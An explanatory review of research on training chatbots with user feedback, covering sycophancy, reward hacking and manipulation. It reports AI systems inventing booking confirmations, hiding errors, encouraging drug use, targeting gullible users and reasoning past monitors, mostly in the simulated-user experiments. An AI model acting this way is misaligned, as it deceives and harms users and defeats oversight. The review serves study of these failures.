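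Users also mistake answers they like for good ones. If someone writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, agreement is more pleasant to read than a correction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for this preference in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers conjecture that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer a response that shares it. They did not test this, but if they are right, the bias is a particular problem for deployment feedback, where users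 nearly always rate answers to their own prompts.

Some harm appears only after users have given their rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping chatbot whose customers could not see all the products' features. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three models had it. Such a customer leaves happy and discovers the false claim later. When the researchers trained chatbots on simulated customers' immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. People recruited to try one of these chatbots gave it 3.74 out of 5 before they learned whether the product met their needs, and 2.65 afterwards. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64%.

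Agents can also do things that the user never sees. Suppose an agent is installing software, and the user sees only a log. The agent can discard the installer's error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the log empty, as if the agent had never tried. Suppose a failure is worth −5 to the user and doing nothing is worth 0. A user who thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure will value it at −0.5, so the agent earns 4.5 points more by hiding the error than by showing it.

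*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) uses a similar example to introduce a general proof. With unlimited feedback, ordinary RLHF rewards an agent for how good its work looks to the user. If the resulting policy is worse than the best possible one, it must have at least one of two faults. It makes users overestimate its work more than the best policy would ("deceptive inflation"), or it gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is ("overjustification"), for instance by filling the log with details nobody wants. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the user sees, and that users don't know how the agent behaves. A user who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors could discount empty logs correctly, and the problem would disappear. Experienced users may come closer to knowing this than new ones, but each update can change how often the agent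 hides errors.

Finally, some users give ratings to steer the model. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) lists deliberate steering towards harmful behaviour among the reasons feedback misleads. This is easier when few users rate answers. If a chatbot gives 50,000 answers about an obscure cryptocurrency and users rate 0.1% of them, two hundred accounts that approve of every favourable mention can outvote the 50 honest ratings. Users can also exaggerate without meaning harm. Someone who slightly prefers short answers may give every long one a thumbs-down, hoping to push the model further towards short answers.

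### Changing the person who rates

A conversation can also change the user's opinions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He gives the first one a system shows him −100 points, but it turns him into a believer, and he then gives each new one 100 points. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximises Bob's ratings over three steps or more will convert him.

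A system that considered only the next rating would have no reason to convert Bob, but it would have a reason to show him clickbait, which earns a high rating at once and damages his trust later. A long horizon removes the incentive for clickbait but creates one for conversion. If the developer scores everything by Bob's original views, and he already believes in conspiracy theories when those views are recorded, the system will work to keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice.

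*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) develops a broader theory of this problem. Reward tampering means inappropriately influencing the process that produces the reward, as a chatbot would by making its users more gullible. An agent can also game a reward, which means leaving that process intact and exploiting a flaw in it. A chatbot does this when it writes long answers because raters like length.

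In their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward the agent observes. They draw the situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's actions to its reward. A user's mood and beliefs lie on such a path because answers affect them and they affect ratings. This shows only that tampering is possible, since an arrow marks a possible influence but not its strength. Tampering also doesn't require intention. If answers that make people more gullible also earn higher ratings, training makes those answers more common.

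A policy trained once on old logs can't change the ratings it learns from, because users have already given them. In on-policy training, users rate the policy's own new outputs, so it can influence those ratings. This is a drawback of fresh data, alongside their advantage.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Even with a KL penalty, a small bias can have a large effect. At the optimum, reward minus penalty is the same for every answer to a prompt, because otherwise the policy could do better by shifting probability to the answers where it is higher. This gives

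new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.2 and one answer has a reward 1 point higher than all the alternatives. Its probability grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, relative to theirs. If the reference model gave this answer 1% of the time, the new policy gives it about 60% of the time (1.48 ÷ (1.48 + 0.99)). A one-point advantage corresponds to a preference among only 73% of raters, so if it comes entirely from bias, a mistake made by 73% of them has turned a rare answer into the usual one.

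Shapira and colleagues used this solution to work out that training increases sycophancy exactly when exp(reward ÷ β) has a higher average among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. With a strong penalty, this amounts to comparing their average rewards. With a weak penalty, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make training increase sycophancy, even if correcting answers have a higher average reward. Training cannot amplify an answer that the reference model never gives, because its starting probability is zero.

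They checked the prediction by generating several candidate answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. More candidates meant more sycophancy on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less where it favoured correction. So optimisation strengthens whatever preference is already in the reward, whether for agreeing with users or correcting them. The mathematical results assume unlimited comparison data, so collecting more ratings from the same biased source would not help.

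### Optimising too far

Reward models add errors of their own, and these grow as training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of humans. Its scores counted as the true reward, and smaller reward models learned to imitate its choices. As reinforcement learning pushed up the smaller models' scores, the true reward first rose and then fell. It closely followed

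true reward = d × (a − c log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. The constant c sets how quickly the gains turn into losses, and it was smaller for larger reward models.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model has seen. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping. Noise alone would slow progress but not reverse it. If reward is the sum of true value and independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of reward is split between the two, on average, in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, true value rises by half a point.

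Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to such methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

Deployment feedback is a partial solution because a developer can keep retraining the reward model on reactions to the latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance in k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add c × d × log k to the final true reward. But retraining only corrects the reward model's errors in predicting ratings. They acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between what raters choose and what they actually want. All the biases described above belong to that gap.

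### Why a policy may target some users

Biases also differ between users, and a policy can earn more reward by treating users differently. Suppose an honest answer has a 0.6 chance of approval from any user. A harmful answer, such as telling people they can safely skip their medication, has a 0.9 chance with 2% of users and a 0.1 chance with the rest. The 2% are gameable users, meaning a model can get positive feedback from them by deceptive or harmful means.

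| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.6 |
| Harmful with everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116 |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606 |

A policy earns the most reward by staying honest if it cannot tell users apart, but by harming the 2% if it can. It might recognise them from their writing style, their earlier conversations, or the summaries of user preferences that some methods add to the prompt for personalization. Williams and colleagues found that models trained on simulated users do learn this targeting.

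An A/B test would not expose the problem. By the sample-size formula, detecting a difference of 0.006 takes about 107,000 ratings for each version. A smaller test would probably find no difference, while one large enough to notice would record an improvement. The company might then release the harmful version because of the test. (OpenAI's A/B tests also favoured the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 for sycophancy.)

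Being a small minority doesn't protect gameable users either. The KL-penalised optimum applies to each prompt separately, so when a prompt identifies a gameable user, the other 98% of users have no effect on the answer. If the reference model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time, that answer's reward advantage of 0.3 raises its rate to about 4% when β is 0.2, and to 80% when β is 0.05. For everyone else, the rate falls below one in 1,000. Real training may fall short of this optimum because 2% of users supply few examples to learn from, but more data would bring it closer.

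### What the remedies leave unsolved

Developers can train on several objectives, for instance by combining user ratings with checks for accuracy and harm. In the targeting example, a penalty of more than 0.3 on harmful answers removes the incentive to give them. If the check catches a random half of these answers, the penalty has to exceed 0.6. If it consistently misses a certain kind, such as harmful advice phrased as a question, no penalty is large enough, because training can shift the model toward that kind.

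Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty is β times the logarithm of a ratio, or zero if the logarithm is negative. The ratio is the average of exp(reward ÷ β) among agreeing answers divided by the same average among correcting answers. This penalty changes the original training as little as possible, but it doesn't reduce sycophancy below the reference model's level. The developer also needs a program that detects agreement with false beliefs. This is hard because an answer can endorse a belief through the facts it selects, and the model may learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

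Delaying the rating helps with harm that appears later. Liang and colleagues did this by simulation. After a simulated customer made a choice, a language model worked out what would happen next, and the rating came after that. The chatbot gained nothing by making false promises, because its promises did not affect the simulated outcome. This holds even if the simulation is imperfect. They compared the result with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, again using human participants:

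| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that relied on them could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers. A television's resolution is easy to check, but a developer would have to wait years to see the outcomes of some medical or financial advice. Liang and colleagues also caution that their method may be too simple for long chains of cause and effect. Waiting doesn't correct for a system's influence on its users either. If a system has changed Bob's views, he will still approve a year later. Carroll and colleagues argue that judging a system by the user's final views gives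 it the most freedom to change them.

The remaining option is to optimise less. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests a limit on KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more general case for restraint by proving that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, whereas simple or even random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. But a developer needs some measure of true value to find that amount, and user ratings are a poor one for the reasons above.

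Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can also fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the reference model gives a worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it at a million points. A trained model that gives that answer once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 1,000 points, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.006. A thumbs-up can't cause this directly because it has a fixed maximum, but a reward model's raw score may have no maximum. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly well-behaved scores, so the problem may be rare today.

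Targeting is harder to prevent in this way because the KL divergence is an average over all conversations. Raising the probability of the harmful answer from 1% to 80% for 2% of users adds about 0.064 to that average. Generating two answers to every prompt and keeping the one with the higher reward adds 0.19, about three times as much.

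## What conversation logs show about user feedback

Conversation logs record what users asked, what the model answered and what users wrote next, so researchers can use them to learn how often people react and whether their reactions contain usable information, without training a live product. Several studies found that users often complain and seldom praise, but their findings differ on whether the complaints make good training data. The largest study of ratings also found that users gave unusually high ratings to conversations that might distort their beliefs or decisions.

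### Feedback in ordinary chats

People correct and thank a chatbot much as they would another person, so a developer can collect feedback without asking for it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, made an optimistic case for doing so. One of them read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had at least two user messages. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. There were 101 cases in all:

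| Type of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

About a third of these conversations contained feedback. But two-thirds of all conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M ended after a single answer, so the share of all conversations with feedback is closer to one in nine. Feedback was still more common than with a 2019 chatbot, for which an earlier study found 11 cases of feedback in 100 conversations, although the chatbot made 48 errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users expect more from newer models and talk to them more naturally.

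This feedback was hard to detect automatically. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, flagged 134 passages in the same conversations, but only 58 of them matched the 101 real cases. Some of its mistakes were debatable. For example, after one chatbot explained how it worked, the user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", and Mixtral labeled this new question a request for clarification. Across the whole log, Mixtral extracted 173,859 examples, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. At the same error rate, nearly 100,000 of these would not be feedback.

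The researchers then trained three small models to imitate 8,448 answers that users had apparently praised. A human annotator preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had no chat training, so almost any reasonable conversations might have improved them. When the researchers trained the largest model, Mistral-7B, on the same number of random chats, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers. Further training on complaints, using KTO, raised this to 79%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to chat, and only a few points came from the feedback. The researchers later retitled the paper *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. In its summary, they replaced the claim of "significant performance improvements" with the statement that the feedback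 "shows promise", which fits the evidence better.

### Training on what users complained about

Liu, Zhang and Choi were more sceptical in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Using the same five types, they labelled every user message after the first request in 109 conversations. In the 34 conversations from WildChat, 30 of the second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, even though Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in these conversations. The figures are high partly because the definition is broad and counts any rephrased request as a complaint.

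For larger samples, they had GPT-4o-mini label the messages. On the conversations they had labelled themselves, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback really were feedback, and it found only 36% of the real cases. Their training data therefore contained many mislabelled messages, as well as any noise in the users' feedback.

The researchers checked whether users were complaining about bad answers or refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in every sample and were no more common before complaints, so most complaints were probably about answer quality. Praise was less trustworthy, because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found that users often praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused.

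Liu and colleagues also scored users' requests on seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and creativity. In LMSYS, random requests averaged 0.31, requests that led to complaints 0.23 and requests that led to praise 0.18. Many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones (0.33 against 0.31), but only because they were much more creative. On the other six qualities, they averaged 0.30, against 0.33 for random requests. A developer who trains only on praised answers would therefore get an odd selection of requests. For this reason, they focused on complaints, but they didn't test whether complaints about well-written requests are more useful than complaints about vague ones.

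Their main question was whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint than from its polarity (positive or negative). For each request that had led to a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers, the first from the request alone and the second from the request, the original answer and the complaint. When a reward model was given the complaint, it scored the second answer higher only 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat. Without the complaint, those figures were 19% and 9%.

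Liu and colleagues then trained two models with 7 billion parameters. Vicuna already had chat training, while Mistral did not. MT-Bench consists of 80 short, two-part questions, and WildBench of long, detailed requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers, and higher scores are better. These are the results for training on WildChat:

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
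|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers informed by the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

KTO used only the polarity of the feedback. It helped Mistral a good deal but did little for Vicuna on MT-Bench and made it slightly worse on WildBench. This is compatible with the optimistic result from 2024, which also came from models without chat training. KTO scored lower than the other methods, but those methods also taught the models to imitate GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't prove that polarity is useless.

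The last two rows test the complaints' content more fairly, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of answers to requests of the same kind. When it read the complaints, both models' scores rose on MT-Bench but fell on WildBench, by almost 20 points for Mistral. With LMSYS data, only Vicuna's score rose on MT-Bench, and both models' scores again fell on WildBench.

One possible reason is that WildBench requests are about five times as long and usually spell out what the user wants. Complaints often reveal something the user didn't say. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow stated ones less closely. For example, if many users in the training data asked for more detail, the model might write 300 words for someone who asked for 100.

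### Did the judges miss the improvement?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that complaints are useful but automated judges fail to detect the resulting improvement. If a model can't find an error without a user's help, a similar model acting as the judge may not find it either. The judge may then prefer a well-presented answer that is still wrong.

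To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of errors into answers that OpenAI's o3 model had given to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. It also wrote the short complaint that a user might send. Two models then revised each faulty answer with and without the complaint, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether the error was gone. The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 examples from real conversations, this time checking whether the revision dealt with the user's complaint.

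| Source of the complaint | Model revising the answer | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted error | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real user | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real user | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Even a complaint that the answer was wrong, with no further detail, raised the success rate on inserted errors by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

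The researchers next asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better overall, without showing it the complaint. For real conversations, it usually chose the revision written without the complaint. When only the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision in just 34% of cases if Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% if Qwen had. For conversations with inserted errors, the corresponding figures were 55% and 81%.

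Another test supported their explanation. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had removed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it needed the complaint to fix it. The researchers also found that complaints led to more changes in content and fewer in style, while the judge tended to reward style.

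The evidence from inserted errors is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong. Human annotators also agreed closely with the automatic check (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, so the figure of 34% is much less certain. The measure also favours the revision informed by the complaint, because it scores whether the model did what the user wanted, and the other revision was made without that information.

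The two studies conflict over how to interpret comparisons between revised answers. The criticism of automated judges applies directly to Liu and colleagues' reward model, which strongly preferred answers written without the complaint when it wasn't shown the complaint. Showing it the complaint removed most of that preference but did not reverse it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps a model repair the answer that prompted it, while Liu and colleagues tested whether training on thousands of repairs improves answers to other people's requests. A model could succeed at the first and fail at the second. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to extend to training, but they didn't train any models. A biased judge might explain some of the losses on WildBench, but the same judge recorded gains on MT-Bench, which has easier questions.

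Which complaints each study used may also explain part of the difference. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but other people asking for pasta may want cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove complaints that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% remained. Liu and colleagues did not filter complaints this way. The most useful next experiment would be to train on generally applicable complaints and measure the results with software tests or human experts.

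### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

Complaints at least point to something the user disliked, but approval is harder to interpret because a user may be pleased with an answer that harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

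A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values or what they did next. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each form of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates for severe cases:

| Form of potential | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
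|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | A user says they trust only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each form. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The rates for severe cases are approximate because, although over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, an error of one level can label a moderate case severe.

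The falsehoods usually came from users rather than Claude. A user would propose a theory, Claude would agree, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user would then build on it. Users also asked Claude to judge their partners or to write complete messages to send them, and they usually accepted what Claude wrote.

To find out how people felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. The researchers found the same pattern across topics.

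The share of thumbs-ups for value judgements and actions fell well below average when the conversation contained signs that the harm had occurred. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and then returned with remarks such as "it wasn't me". This drop resembles the result of the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, where people lowered their ratings after learning the outcome. But it is weaker evidence, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it poorly.

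Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed what Claude had told them. As in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, a later rating would probably not reveal the harm.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (another name for a reward model) favours answers with disempowerment potential. They wrote 3,600 conversations designed to invite such answers and kept the 360 that worked best. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose among them. Giving the preference model more answers to choose from didn't much change how often it chose a disempowering one. It sometimes chose a disempowering answer when a better one was available, but it lacked the strong preference for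 such answers that users seemed to show in their thumbs-ups.

That result is only partly reassuring. The preference model was trained on more than users' approval, so the test doesn't show what a model trained on thumbs-ups alone would prefer. The prompts were also artificial, and the grading model sometimes gave different grades to answers with no apparent difference.

### What the logs leave out

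*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Logs contain the other users' conversations, but if those users never expressed an opinion, a better method of detecting feedback can't recover it. The choice of log also matters because public datasets, as Anthropic acknowledges, contain more casual use than is typical, and companies studying their own data often address their own questions rather than those of outside researchers.

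Logs also usually end before the consequences appear. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they would miss a user who sent a message written by Claude and regretted it the next day, unless that person returned to the same conversation. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regrettable actions in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low.

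A clear trend in a log may have several causes. Among rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users may also have had fewer ordinary mistakes to report as models improved, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those they rated. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

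The high ratings are similarly ambiguous. People who ask a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may rate it highly whatever it replies, and the log contains no rating from the same person for a more careful answer. The log also can't show how a model would change if a developer rewarded it for those thumbs-ups, because none of these conversations came from a model trained that way.

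## Experiments that train models on simulated users

To test what happens when a developer rewards a chatbot for thumbs-ups, Williams and colleagues trained one on ratings from simulated users. Language models played the users, because an experiment on real people might harm them. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded and agree with extreme political views, because the simulated users gave higher ratings when it did. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, it learned to give such answers to those users and behave well with the rest.

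### Four settings and their simulated users

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for it, in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What earned a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user with a problem such as gambling, anger or drug use is tempted to give in to it | Encouragement to give in |
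| Booking help | A user wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool always returns an error | Not mentioning the error |
| Advice on risky actions | An undecided user asks whether to do something such as start smoking or skip medication | Persuading the user to do it, because the simulated user then has a good time |
| Political questions | A user asks about a topic in words that hint at their politics | Agreement |

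The chatbot had information that would help it please these users. In therapy conversations, it received a profile of the user's history and character traits, labelled as its memory. In booking conversations, it received the tool's error message but the user didn't, so the user couldn't tell a false confirmation from a real one. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In the advice setting, GPT-4o-mini did this instead because Llama's reactions were not realistic enough. The researchers wanted occasional thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, as in a real product, but the simulators were bad at giving them. They therefore counted the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations (ten out of 160) as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and discarded the rest.

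The researchers trained the chatbot on these examples with KTO, collected new conversations from the updated version and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answers were harmful, for example by checking for lies about bookings. In the advice setting, the simulation recorded whether the user went ahead with the risky action.

### What the chatbot learned

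Before training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as the ratings rose:

| Setting | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking help | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on risky actions | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | 6.8 | 9.6 |

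In one conversation, a chef who had survived a heroin overdose asked about taking "a small hit" before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot told him to go ahead. In another, it told an organ-transplant patient that missing one dose of medication probably wouldn't matter. When a booking went wrong, it invented a confirmation, carried on as if nothing had happened, or suggested that the user might not want the booking.

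Some of these habits spread to settings the chatbot had not trained in. After training only on risky advice, it also lied about bookings, and its booking rating rose from 2.9 to 7.7. After training on therapy talk, it scored 9.6 on political questions, the same as after training on politics. But after training on politics, its booking rating fell slightly, to 2.5.

### Targeting a small minority

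Every user in those runs was gameable. That assumption is reasonable for bookings, since no user can see the error, but many people who ask for help with an addiction want honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of gameable and non-gameable users. The profiles of gameable users described them as dependent on the chatbot or easily convinced by it, while the other users were independent and gave higher ratings to good advice.

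When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to target them. The researchers tested it on two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When his profile described him as open to feedback, the chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. When his profile described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it told him to yell more often and said his wife should be more submissive.

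A developer would have trouble noticing this in the ratings. Gameable users' average rating rose from 4.3 to 6.5, and everyone else's rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The average for the whole population rose from about 6.7 to 7.1, and nearly all of that increase came from users whom the chatbot treated well. By contrast, training with only gameable users cut independent users' rating to 1.4, which any company would notice.

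The team's blog post *Targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing* reports almost the same amount of harmful behaviour towards gameable users whatever their share of the population. The team argues that the number of examples matters more than the share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training text. If a service had a million conversations like these, 2% of them with gameable users, and 1% of users gave ratings, it would collect about 200 ratings from gameable users. The share still seems to matter somewhat, since the chatbot's score of 6.5 is well below the 8.6 it reached when every user was gameable.

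Profiles that describe users as gullible also make targeting easier than it might be in practice. Williams and colleagues tried less obvious clues, with half of the users gameable. When the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster. It had more trouble without profiles when the opening messages differed only subtly, but a second turn of conversation helped. It could also learn from the second turn when the opening messages were identical. In these two harder versions, about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users were harmful. The researchers expect these figures to depend on how common gameable users are, so the experiments don't show that the chatbot could learn to target them from subtle clues if they made up only 2% of users.

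### Benchmarks and written reasoning

Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect the changes. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first measures how much a user's opinion affects the chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures how much its comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution depend on whether the user likes or wrote it. The toxicity test gives the chatbot unfinished sentences and records how often at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Higher scores are worse:

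| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

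The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, probably because the test questions contain no sign of a gameable user. The chatbot that lied about bookings scored the same as the original. Outside evaluators would struggle to design a better test because they don't have the training conversations that the developer has.

Williams and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the reasoning of a therapy chatbot trained on users of whom 10% were gameable. They gave it a scratchpad to write in before answering. One user, Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and was considering taking some to stay awake at work. When his profile contained the traits of a gameable user, the chatbot wrote a plan to make the drug sound like "a necessary evil" and not mention its harms. When his profile contained an independent user's traits, it wrote a plan to remind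 him of the dangers of relapse.

In its scratchpad, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user. The chatbot wrote that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", and it appeared even though the chatbot had never used a scratchpad in training. The chatbot rarely wrote openly about exploiting someone's weaknesses, so a monitor searching for malicious intentions would miss most of these cases.

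This evidence is weaker than the ratings. The researchers give examples rather than frequencies, and they used an unusual prompt with repeated requests for the chatbot to explain its motives. Written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces the answer. The scratchpad also changed the behaviour they wanted to study. When the booking chatbot had one, it stopped inventing confirmations, although it still didn't mention the error.

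### Safety data and filtering

The researchers tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in therapy talk. But the benchmark scores improved greatly, as the table shows, so a developer who relied on them would conclude that the harmful therapy chatbot was safer than the original.

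The other approach used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. The versions tested included giving GPT-4o-mini written principles, having it score harm from 1 to 5, and using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, most clearly in therapy conversations, but no version solved the problem or worked best in every setting.

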